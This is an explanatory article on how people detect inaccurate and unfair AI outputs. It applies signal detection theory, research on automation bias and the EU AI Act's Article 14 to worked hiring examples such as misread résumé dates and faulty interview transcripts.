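# What makes people reliably detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs

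## What it means for a person to catch an AI error

Human oversight of AI means that a person supervises an AI system, usually with the authority to change how it operates or what effects it has. Lawmakers and companies rely on it in hiring, medicine, credit scoring and public administration, where a wrong or discriminatory output can do serious harm. Oversight works only if the person can tell bad outputs from good ones. Psychologists, computer scientists and legal scholars study when people manage this and why they often fail.

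### A hiring manager and a hundred scores

Suppose a delivery company is hiring dispatchers. An AI system scores each application from 0 to 100, and everyone who scores 70 or more gets an interview. The hiring manager reviews the scores before any invitations go out. She is the *overseer*, the person whose task is to check an AI system's outputs and act when one is bad.

One applicant has worked as a dispatcher for eleven years, but the software misreads the dates on his résumé as one year and gives him a 48. That score is an *inaccurate output* because it does not match the facts. Two other applicants have the same license and years of experience, but one scores 75 and the other, who took eight months of parental leave, scores 66. The company has a written rule that parental leave must not count against anyone. The 66 is an *unfair output* because it violates this stated fairness standard.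 There are several possible fairness standards, and nobody could settle whether the score was unfair without choosing one. Unfairness can also appear across the whole set of scores. If women score six points below equally qualified men on average, the manager may find nothing odd in any single application.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses *error* to cover both inaccuracy and unfairness. The shared word is useful because the manager can respond to both in the same two ways, by flagging the score or letting it pass. Each score is either an error or sound, so each check has four possible outcomes. Suppose 10 of her 100 scores are errors, 6 inaccurate and 4 unfair, and she flags 12.

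| | The score is an error (10) | The score is sound (90) |
|---|---|---|
| She flags it | Hit: 7 | False alarm: 5 |
| She passes it | Miss: 3 | Correct rejection: 85 |

("Correct rejection" sounds odd for a score that she accepts. What she rejects is the idea that something is wrong with it.)

She is right about 92 scores out of 100, but a manager who never flags anything would be right about 90. When errors are rare, the share of correct judgments shows very little about whether anyone is catching them, so hits and false alarms need separate counts. These counts also make it possible to distinguish her sensitivity (how well she tells errors from sound scores) from her threshold (how much evidence she wants before she objects). Inaccurate and unfair scores need separate counts too. If six of her seven hits are inaccurate scores, she has caught every inaccurate score but only one of the four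 unfair ones, a difference that her overall hit rate of 70% doesn't show.

The mistakes also affect different people. A miss keeps the man with eleven years of experience out of the interview. A false alarm wastes the manager's time, and it also harms an applicant if she replaces a sound score with her own worse judgment.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

Flagging a score has no effect unless someone then corrects it, asks for a second opinion or stops using the system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. In their account, an overseer can intervene only if she understands enough to recognize when action is needed and has enough control to take it.

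*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs *causal power*, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. She needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the situation, including which risk is present and which action would reduce it. She needs self-control, which a job can undermine by being too dull for anyone to concentrate on. She also has to want to reduce the risk. A hiring manager can fail on any one of these while doing well on the others. For example, if her company ignores her objections by default, she has what the paper calls a pseudo-option, and catching the AI's errors helps no one.

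Detection comes first because the power to correct errors is nearly useless without it. Suppose a manager can override any of a hundred scores, ten of which are wrong, but cannot tell which ten. If she overrides ten at random, she will on average change one wrong score and nine sound ones. She could override all hundred, but then the company would have no use for the system. Detection does not depend on the power to correct in the same way, because she can spot an error that she has no means of correcting.

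Someone other than the manager can also detect errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone watches how a system behaves over many cases and may then retrain or redesign it. An analyst with three months of scores could find the six-point gap between men and women that the manager had no way of seeing. Systemic oversight also depends on detection, because no one can fix the gap until someone notices it.

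### Why the question matters in practice

Most companies that use AI in hiring appear to keep a person involved in the decision. In a 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Wilson and colleagues tested what that person contributes by having 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes per round to choose three of five candidates to interview. The researchers matched the candidates' work histories for quality and simulated the AI recommendations, so they could control how strongly these favored one racial group. Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they saw no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants favored the same group as the system up to 90% of the time.

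The experiment is strong evidence that a person in the loop can pass on a system's bias without correcting it. It is weaker evidence about detection, because participants chose candidates rather than flagging recommendations. Their choices cannot show whether they overlooked the bias or noticed it and followed the recommendations anyway.

Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which compared shortlists on a gender-fairness score where higher means fairer. The algorithm's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Shortlists that recruiters selected from the recommendations scored 0.791, and those from recruiters who searched by hand scored 0.813. So the human check removed much of the bias, but not all of it. This study also didn't count how often people flagged a problem, and a recruiter can make a shortlist fairer without noticing that the recommendations were unfair.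 The two studies differ in the kind of bias, the people and the setting, and any or all of these differences could explain the different results.

Human oversight can reassure people even when it catches few errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, describes growing evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, even where the human improves nothing. It also notes that organizations adopt AI systems because these may outperform people, yet ask people to spot the systems' errors. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), says that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful outcomes, and that organizations should not use that human to deflect accountability.

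### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has nonetheless made human oversight a legal duty. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places the strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk, so the delivery company's scoring system would qualify.

Article 14 deals with oversight. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (roughly, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a provider must enable overseers to:

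- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it, including for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system, by a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

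The top three items mostly serve detection and the other two serve intervention. The intervention items are much easier to verify, since an auditor can press a stop button. Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate and no limit on false alarms. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that auditors who turn the article into a checklist may assume compliance without ensuring that oversight works. The hiring manager could have a training certificate and a working override button, and her employer might still not know what share of errors she catches.

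As of early December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules shortly before then, partly because of late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law (Annex I). According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, only one harmonized standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out, and the rest were still in development.

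The high-risk rules also exempt scoring systems already on the market before December 2027 until their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged system without these duties for some time. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Automation bias

Article 14 names one psychological obstacle, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to discount evidence against it. Most discussions of oversight start with this bias. An older definition, which Sterz and colleagues quote, describes people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On that account, the manager takes the 48 as a summary of the résumé and never reads the dates.

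The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarizes research on how people respond to errors by automated systems. Studies of older, non-AI automation, in settings such as aviation, found that people overlook problems the system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. Researchers have found the same bias with AI, in highly automated tasks and in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis. Its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The report's main example is a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favorably.

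The effort result is a good reason to distinguish detection from intervention. A wrong label can stay in the data because someone noticed it but didn't make the effort to fix it, or because they accepted it to avoid looking closely and so never detected the error. A one-click correction would help in the first case but do little in the second.

Automation bias also describes only errors of too much trust in a system. Sterz and colleagues point out that people sometimes trust a system too little, or themselves too much, and override outputs that were accurate or fair. Telling the hiring manager to be more suspicious could reduce her misses but increase her false alarms. The term also explains little about a particular miss, because it only restates that she accepted the score too readily. The right remedy depends on whether she never opened the résumé, read it but found nothing to compare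 the score with, or had a doubt and judged it too weak to raise.

### What a framework of detection factors should do

Researchers have sorted the influences on an overseer in several ways. Sterz and colleagues group them into the technical design of the system, the individual and the environment. Gaube and colleagues use human, technical and organizational factors. Langer and colleagues use task factors (the checking job), system factors (the AI system and its interface) and person factors (the overseer). The groupings overlap heavily. A company using any of them would remember to look beyond the software, but it could not predict the effect of a change from the grouping alone.

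A framework for error detection has to name the factors that affect detection, explain the process through which each one works, and use this to predict the effect of a design change. Langer and colleagues address the process by asking whether a factor changes a person's sensitivity to errors or their threshold for judging an output to be wrong. They offer their factors as examples of what may matter, so the predictions still need to be tested experimentally.

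Suppose the delivery company is weighing two changes to the manager's screen. One would show, next to each score, the facts that the software extracted from the résumé, such as "experience: 1 year". The other would add a banner reminding her that the system makes mistakes. The manager can check the extracted facts against the résumé, so she should catch more misread dates without objecting to more sound scores. Her hits might rise from 7 to 9, for example, while her false alarms stay at 5. The banner contains no information about any particular applicant. If it only makes her readier to object, her hits may also rise to 9, but her false alarms will rise too, perhaps to 20. Neither change should do much for the applicant who took parental leave, because the manager would need to see the comparable application beside his.

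These predictions are useful because they can turn out to be wrong. If the company tries the banner and hits go up while false alarms stay at 5, the banner did something other than make the manager readier to object, perhaps by getting her to read the résumés.

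## The signal detection model: telling errors apart and deciding to object

The two changes to the manager's screen should have different effects because one would improve her sensitivity and the other would lower her threshold. Langer and colleagues take these concepts from signal detection theory, a mathematical theory of how people and machines decide whether something is present when the evidence is unclear. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) traces the theory to 1954, when engineers used it to measure how well electronic receivers picked up noisy radio signals. In the same year, researchers applied it to people trying to detect signals they could barely perceive. A 1966 book by David Green and John Swets then spread it through psychology.

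The theory built on an older idea from psychophysics, the study of how physical events relate to what people perceive. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed that the same stimulus produces a slightly different sensation each time. Someone who lifts a 20-gram weight and then an 18-gram one will therefore occasionally feel that the lighter one is heavier. If she says so, she is reporting what she felt rather than guessing.

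In *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, O'Brien and Feldman point out that people can find a case hard to classify even when they can clearly perceive all the information about it. If you know only that a person is 5 feet 6 inches tall, you can't be sure whether that person is a man or a woman. An operator who has to decide from temperature readings whether a cooling system is failing has the same kind of problem, and so does the hiring manager. She can easily read the number 48, but it could belong to a weak applicant or to a strong one whose dates the software misread.

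### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose the manager compares each score with the résumé and forms an impression of how wrong the score looks. Signal detection theory represents this impression as a single number, the strength of the evidence. The evidence varies among sound scores, because some applicants have unusual careers that make a correct score look odd. It also varies among errors, because some are glaring and others look plausible. On average, errors look worse than sound scores. A graph of how often each strength of evidence occurs would therefore show two partly overlapping bell curves, with the curve for errors further to the right.

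The manager has to set a threshold somewhere along this scale and flag every score to the right of it. On the error curve, scores to the right of the threshold are hits and scores to the left are misses. On the sound curve, scores to the right are false alarms and scores to the left are correct rejections.

If she moves the line to the left, she gets more hits but also more false alarms, and moving it to the right reduces both. As long as the curves overlap, no position catches every error without also flagging some sound scores. To get more hits without more false alarms, she needs the curves to be further apart, which means errors have to look more different from sound scores. Her sensitivity is the distance between the centers of the two curves.

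O'Brien and Feldman illustrate this with a phone ringing while music plays. The ring is easier to detect when it stands out more clearly from the music. Someone expecting an important call hears no better than usual, but she has a lower threshold for getting up, so she responds more readily and sometimes walks over to a phone that never rang.

### Calculating sensitivity and threshold

Nobody can observe the two curves directly, but it's possible to work out their separation from two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of errors that the overseer flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that she flags. The formulas are:

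d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations (the usual unit for the width of a bell curve). For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84.

The formulas for d′ and c follow from the picture. If the sound curve is centered at 0, the error curve at d′, and the threshold is at t, then F is the share of the sound curve to the right of t, so z(F) = −t. H is the share of the error curve to the right of t, so z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′. Adding them, halving the sum and changing the sign gives c = t − d′/2, which is how far the threshold lies to the right of the midpoint between the curves. An overseer with a c of 0 has no bias for or against flagging, and one with a positive c is reluctant to flag.

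Consider two overseers, Ines and Paul, who each check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are errors.

| | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| False alarm rate (F) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | 0.80 |
| Errors flagged, of 50 | 40 | 26 |
| Sound outputs flagged, of 950 | 190 | about 48 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 35% |
| Share of all judgments that are right | 80% | 93% |

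Ines and Paul are almost equally good at telling errors from sound outputs, but Paul wants more evidence before he objects. An employer who counted only caught errors would therefore prefer Ines, while one who counted all correct judgments would prefer Paul. Sending Paul on an error-spotting course because he misses 24 errors would make little sense unless Ines went too. He could match her 40 hits by objecting more readily, but the 14 extra hits would come with about 142 extra false alarms, or about ten for each additional error caught.

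The hit rate alone is therefore a poor target. An overseer who flags 80% of outputs at random will catch about 80% of errors, as Ines will, but will have a d′ of 0.

The same formulas apply to the hiring manager. At the moment she flags 7 of 10 errors and 5 of 90 sound scores, so her d′ is about 2.1 and her c is about 0.5. With the warning banner, she would flag 9 errors and 20 sound scores. Her d′ would stay close to 2.0 while her c would fall to about −0.3. If the screen showed the extracted facts instead, she would flag 9 errors and still only 5 sound scores, and her d′ would rise to about 2.9. (With only ten errors, real estimates would be very uncertain.)

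In the last case, c would also fall, from about 0.5 to 0.2, even though the manager had not become any readier to object to a sound score. This is because c measures the line's distance from the midpoint between the curves. When the error curve moves to the right, the midpoint does too, so a line that stays in the same place ends up closer to it. The false alarm rate is therefore worth checking before concluding from a fall in c that an overseer has relaxed her standard.

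### Where the best threshold lies

Whether Ines or Paul is right depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Once we know both, we can use signal detection theory to calculate the best threshold.

Suppose an output produces evidence of a certain strength. If the overseer flags it, she gains the value of a hit if it is an error and pays the cost of a false alarm if it is sound. If she passes it, she gains the value of a correct rejection if it is sound and pays the cost of a miss if it is an error. Flagging is the better bet when:

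P(error, given the evidence) × (value of hit + cost of miss) > P(sound, given the evidence) × (value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)

The left side is how much better it is to object to an error than to accept it, multiplied by the probability that this output is an error. The right side is how much better it is to accept a sound output than to object to it, multiplied by the probability that this output is sound.

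By Bayes' rule, the odds that the output is an error equal the odds before anyone looked at it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often errors produce evidence of this strength than sound outputs do. Rearranging the inequality shows that the overseer should flag the output when the likelihood ratio is higher than:

β* = [P(sound) / P(error)] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

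Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give this formula for people who check AI-assisted work for unsupported statements. To turn β* into a position on the evidence scale, one more step is necessary. With two normal curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at any point is d′ times the distance of that point from the midpoint. The best threshold is therefore:

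c* = ln β* / d′

An overseer as sensitive as Ines reviews outputs of which 5% are errors, so sound outputs outnumber errors by 19 to 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and both kinds of correct judgment are equally good, β* is 19, its logarithm is 2.94, and c* is 2.94 / 1.68, or about 1.75. At that threshold she flags about 18% of the errors, or 9 of the 50. Given her sensitivity and these assumptions, no other threshold would give better results overall.

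When errors are this rare, an output that looks moderately suspicious is much more likely to be sound than to be an error. Five of every six outputs that Ines flags are sound. If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the overseer should flag an output only when it is more likely than not to be an error, and few outputs look that suspicious.

The answer changes greatly when misses do more harm. The table below keeps d′ at 1.68 and the share of errors at 5%. The left column shows the ratio of the stakes for an error (the value of a hit plus the harm of a miss) to the stakes for a sound output (the value of a correct rejection plus the harm of a false alarm).

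| Stakes for an error, relative to a sound output | Best threshold (c*) | Errors caught, of 50 | Sound outputs flagged, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.75 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 times | 0.79 | 26 | 48 |
| 19 times | 0 | 40 | 190 |
| 100 times | −0.99 | 48 | 530 |

If missing an error is 19 times as bad as flagging a sound output, the higher stakes exactly offset the rarity of errors, and the best threshold is the midpoint, which Ines uses. Paul's threshold is best if missing an error is about 5 times as bad. At 100 times, an overseer using the best threshold flags more than half of all sound outputs, and the company may reasonably question whether the system is worth using.

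Gaube and colleagues describe three ways for oversight to be effective. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person and the AI system together perform better than either would alone. This can be hard to achieve. Suppose that every correct flag leads to a correction and every false alarm replaces a sound output with a wrong one. Without oversight, 50 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong. The best overseer when misses and false alarms are equally harmful would reduce this to about 45, but Paul would raise it to about 72 and Ines to 200. They may still be worth employing if the errors they remove are much more harmful than the ones they add, or if someone checks each flagged output again before changing it.

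Better evidence lets an overseer catch far more errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong, and missing an error is as bad as objecting to a correct output, the best overseer with a d′ of 1 catches fewer than 1% of errors. With a d′ of 3, she catches about 70%. She should object more often in the second case because her suspicions are more often right, not because she is braver.

### When a miss is the overseer's fault

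When a harmful error gets through, the person who approved it wasn't necessarily careless. In the calculation above, an overseer who missed 41 of 50 errors could have been as attentive as anyone and used exactly the right threshold given how she weighed misses against false alarms. If the company wanted her to treat a miss as 19 times worse than a false alarm, it had to tell her so and give her time to deal with 190 false alarms. If it rewarded her all year for speed and few complaints, it shouldn't then judge her by one miss that made the news.

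An overseer may also miss a larger share of errors because the AI system has improved. Suppose a new version makes errors in 1% of outputs, down from 5%, and the remaining errors are as hard to spot as before. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an overseer who decides optimally when to object would now catch only 3% of the errors. Despite this low hit rate, fewer errors would get past her in total than before.

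Her sensitivity is also limited by the information on the screen. In an experiment by O'Brien and Feldman, participants judged from four gauges whether a system was malfunctioning. Readings averaged 3 for a normal system and 4 for a malfunctioning one, but varied so much that a single gauge supported a d′ of only 0.65. Four independent gauges together supported a d′ of 1.3, because combining independent sources of equal quality multiplies d′ by the square root of their number. With a threshold at the midpoint, an operator who used all four gauges perfectly would still miss about 26% of malfunctions through no fault of her own, and her employer would need to buy better gauges to reduce that rate.

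Something similar may happen in hospitals. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment suggesting that physicians may find it difficult to detect malfunctions in the AI systems they use. The paper therefore proposes that hospitals and developers may need to share the accountability. They can use monitoring tools to look for malfunctions at scale, whereas a physician sees patients one by one and is usually short of time.

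An overseer who misses an error may still have seen some sign of it. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) studied people who fail to report an object in plain view because they are concentrating on something else. Participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on one trial an unexpected red line appeared to the side. In the first experiment, 28.6% of them said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. When told that there had been a line and asked which side it was on, 63.6% of this group chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

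To find out why people denied seeing an extra object, Nartker and colleagues added trials without one, so they could count false alarms. In their fifth experiment, 71% of people who were shown an object reported one, as did 7.2% of those who were shown none. These rates give a c of 0.45, so the group needed a good deal of evidence to say yes. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may have doubted what they saw, worried that they couldn't identify it if asked, or feared looking as though they had neglected their assigned task. A manager who vaguely feels that a score is off, and who would have to justify an objection to her boss, has similar reasons to keep quiet. The comparison is limited because each participant contributed only one critical trial, so the figures describe the group rather than any one person. Participants also had no warning that anything unusual might appear, while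 an overseer knows that errors exist.

Some misses are still the overseer's fault. A manager who never opened the résumés had a d′ close to 0, though she had the evidence to do better. A manager who raised almost no doubts, after her employer told her to raise every one, set her threshold for objecting too high. It is fair to compare both with what a good overseer could have achieved given the same evidence, error rate and consequences. Peh and colleagues define over-reliance on AI as a threshold that lets too much through for the stakes involved, and they treat reflexive suspicion as the opposite mistake. Under that definition, we can't conclude from a count of misses alone that someone relied on the system too much.

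We also shouldn't expect overseers to find c* by themselves. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) summarizes earlier research suggesting that people who received a yes-or-no diagnosis from an automated aid moved their threshold in the direction of the diagnosis, but by less than they should have. If so, they relied on the aid too little, which is the reverse of automation bias. The paper set out to test this account by measuring how efficiently people used such aids. Even if the account is right only for some tasks, it is a reason to measure an overseer's threshold before telling her to be more suspicious.

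### Task, system and person factors

Langer and colleagues illustrate their task, system and person factors with examples of people looking for unfair outputs. The same questions about sensitivity and threshold apply to inaccurate outputs, and they consider signal detection theory straightforward to use there.

Factors in the same group can change different parameters. Among task factors, extra minutes for each résumé should raise the manager's sensitivity if she spends them reading, while having to write a report on every flag would probably raise her threshold. Among person factors, knowing what dispatchers do should help her tell a wrong score from a right one, while a fear of annoying her boss would make her less willing to object. Time pressure could plausibly both lower her sensitivity and raise her threshold.

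The theory makes its clearest predictions about task factors. O'Brien and Feldman expect people to say yes less often as signals become rarer, and to move their threshold when the rewards and penalties change. These changes in the task give people no new information about a particular case, so they should not affect d′.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) applied the framework to system factors by testing different ways of presenting AI advice. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI assistance. Three groups received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation.

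Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the thresholds did. Compared with people who had no assistance, c was 0.19 lower in the group with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with an added explanation and 0.21 lower with the exploration tool, so people in these groups needed less evidence to declare that a theme was present. In the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation, the threshold did not differ significantly from that of people working alone, although they took much longer over each decision (48.5 seconds, against 28.9 with a recommendation alone). A company that compared only accuracy would have found no significant difference between the interfaces and chosen the fastest.

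In the same experiment, participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but knowledge had no effect on the threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices to a shift in their standard of evidence. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, since the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles and each made only 20 judgments. It is still a useful warning for companies that hope to solve the problem by hiring experienced people.

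*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two further experiments, in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. One varied what participants learned before they started, and the other varied the design of the information they saw while checking. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors.

Results like these are easy to misread because researchers define a hit differently. Benk and Miller count a hit when a person finds a theme that is really there, so their c measures how readily people report a theme, not how readily they object to the AI system. To measure how readily people object, researchers would have to look separately at the trials in which the recommendation was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts a hit when a person accepts correct advice and a false alarm when a person accepts incorrect advice, using only cases where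 the person and the AI system initially disagreed.

Swapping the definitions in this way leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. Paul flags 52% of errors and 5% of sound outputs, so he accepts 48% of errors and 95% of sound outputs. His c is 0.80 when the task is defined as detecting errors, which makes him look cautious, and −0.80 when it is defined as accepting advice, which makes him look lax. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who compared c across two papers without checking the definitions could draw the opposite of the correct conclusion.

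### How realistic the assumptions are

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, one for sound outputs and one for errors. This is doubtful for AI errors. Sound outputs may resemble one another, while errors range from a date that is off by a month to an applicant listed with 140 years of experience. The curve for errors would then be wider.

Suppose the error curve is twice as wide as the sound curve, with the centers still 1.68 apart in units of the sound curve's standard deviation. If the overseer uses a threshold that gives 20% false alarms, she catches 66% of errors and the formula gives a d′ of 1.26. If she uses a stricter threshold that gives 5% false alarms, she catches 51% and the formula gives 1.66. The higher d′ makes her appear better at telling errors apart, although the evidence is the same in both cases. A banner that only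 lowered her threshold would therefore appear to reduce her sensitivity, and the company might remove it for the wrong reason.

O'Brien and Feldman recommend that people give ratings, for example from 1 (certainly sound) to 6 (certainly an error), so that a researcher can calculate the hit and false alarm rates at five cut-offs. If d′ changes from one cut-off to the next, the curves probably have different widths. A researcher can also plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every cut-off and measure the area under the resulting curve, which is 0.5 for someone who can't tell errors from sound outputs and 1 for someone who always can. Kornbrot compared several methods for analyzing confidence ratings and found that measures based on such areas were the most consistent.

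The simple model also assumes that cases are independent and that the threshold is fixed. O'Brien and Feldman describe a 1971 experiment in which people classified heights as male or female. The results supported a fixed threshold, but those people were not working with an AI system. In Benk and Miller's study, thresholds fell between the training phase and the test phase for people who received a recommendation alone or with an explanation, so an average over the whole session would hide the change. AI errors also tend to come in batches. If the software misreads every résumé that puts the day before the month, the manager may miss the first few, work out the pattern and then catch all the rest. We therefore learn much less about her from fifty errors with one cause than from fifty unrelated errors.

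Counting hits also requires someone who knows which outputs are errors. That person can check a candidate's years of experience by phoning a former employer, but whether an output is unfair depends on the standard used. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) retells an example from Langer and colleagues in which a system selects 30% of women and 40% of men for interview. These rates are unfair under the provider's standard, but the company using the system may judge the process fair. Whether the company has missed an error or disagrees with the provider depends on whose standard defines the truth, and a calculation of d′ would treat the two alike.

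Some cases may have no clear answer under any standard. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that standard signal detection theory can lead to wrong conclusions when the definition of a signal is fuzzy. In their alternative, an event can be a signal to some degree, so a single response can be partly a hit and partly a false alarm. This would suit a score that is five points too low better than a yes-or-no label would. But somebody would have to decide how much of an error five points is, and people may disagree about that too.

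The last simplification is treating the overseer's judgment as yes or no. Real overseers can ask a colleague, put an application aside or change a score slightly. Ratings capture some of this, and a long AI-written text can be split into statements that the overseer accepts or corrects one by one, as Peh and colleagues do. But the model starts from the strength of the evidence and doesn't cover how the overseer got it, so flagging a wrong score still counts as a hit whatever the reason. If the manager flags the 48 because she thinks the applicant's license should have earned more points, and never notices the misread dates, she gets the same credit as someone who found the real mistake.

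## How evidence of an error reaches the overseer

The signal detection model can show that the hiring manager is bad at telling errors from sound scores, but not why. To find out, her employer has to trace how evidence gets from the AI system to her and where it gets lost. Some frameworks describe this route, and others describe what an overseer needs besides evidence.

### One wrong score and three ways to miss it

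Suppose the delivery company also asks applicants to record answers to interview questions. Software transcribes each recording, and an AI system scores the transcript from 0 to 100. Gaube and colleagues use a system like this as their hiring example. One weakness they list is that poor audio makes transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores.

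Tomasz, whose first language is Polish, records his answers on an old phone next to a kitchen fan. He says he managed forty drivers on the night shift, but the transcript reads "manage for the drivers on the nice ship". He scores 54, when an accurate transcript would have earned him 78, enough for an interview. The 54 is inaccurate because it is based on words he never spoke. If the software makes more transcription errors for non-native speakers than for native speakers, its scores may also be unfair to non-native speakers as a group.

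Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as collecting evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. For this to work, the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. They call the noticing step "information detection", but an overseer can notice a cue (an observable piece of information that bears on whether an output is an error) without detecting the error. For example, the manager can see a warning about the sound and still accept the score.

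At first, the overseer's screen shows only Tomasz's name and his score, 54. The recording and transcript are on the vendor's server. Another applicant scored 54 because his answers were poor, and the two cases look identical to her. Even if she spent an hour on them or took a course on AI errors, she couldn't tell which score is wrong.

A company can also have the right information but fail to get it to the right person in time. Gaube and colleagues warn about cues that are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. If a technician's dashboard shows the sound quality and the manager's screen shows the score, neither person sees both. If the rejections went out on Friday and the sound report arrives on Monday, the report is too late for Tomasz.

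In their hiring example, the manager has a tool that warns her about poor audio and high word error rates. A word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. Calculating it exactly requires a correct transcript, which nobody has for a new applicant. Some cues, including this one, therefore have to be created before they can be displayed. The tool would have to estimate the rate, perhaps from the transcription software's confidence in each word, and it would give no warning if the software got Tomasz's words wrong with high confidence.

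Suppose the company adds a small gray icon next to poor recordings and a link to each transcript. The manager has one afternoon to review 100 applicants, and Tomasz is number 83. She looks at the 54, doesn't see the icon and moves on, although this time the evidence was in front of her. Gaube and colleagues attribute such failures to poor interface design, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. A larger icon might help, but not if it appears next to so many applicants that she learns to ignore it.

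On a better day she sees the icon, opens the transcript and reads about the nice ship. She concludes that Tomasz can't express himself clearly, which matters in a dispatcher, so the 54 now looks right to her. She has mistaken evidence of a transcription error for evidence that the score is correct. To find out whether the problem was Tomasz's answer or the transcript, she would have to play twenty seconds of the recording. She might also assume that the system had already allowed for the bad sound, since it had evidently detected it.

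Gaube and colleagues suggest supporting interpretation with clear standards, training, explanations of why a cue is informative, and feedback on past decisions. They also say that the perceived downsides of errors and interventions affect interpretation. It seems better to treat those downsides separately from interpretation. A manager who realizes that the transcript is probably faulty, but keeps quiet because reopening the case would delay the hiring, has interpreted the evidence correctly. Her threshold for objecting is too high, and teaching her to read transcripts would not lower it.

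Because the steps follow one another, a weak step limits what the company gains from improving the others. Suppose poor audio makes 40 scores wrong. The screen shows a cue for 32 of them, and the manager notices 16 of those cues and correctly interprets 8.

| Change to the arrangement | Cue on screen | Cue noticed | Cue correctly interpreted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| A cue for every affected score | 40 | 20 | 10 |
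| A warning nobody can overlook | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Training that prevents misreadings | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| The unmissable warning and the training | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The warning and the training each add 8 correct interpretations when the company introduces only one of them. Together they add 24. A company that tried them one at a time might decide that neither was worth the money. (The table covers only wrong scores. Some applicants with bad microphones have correct scores, and a more prominent warning could lead to false alarms about them.)

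### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model, on which this account is based, to explain how people judge things they cannot observe directly. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with personality in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* We cannot see how extraverted a person is, so we infer it from cues such as colorful clothes and a lot of talking. These cues stand between the truth and the judgment, like a lens between an object and its image.

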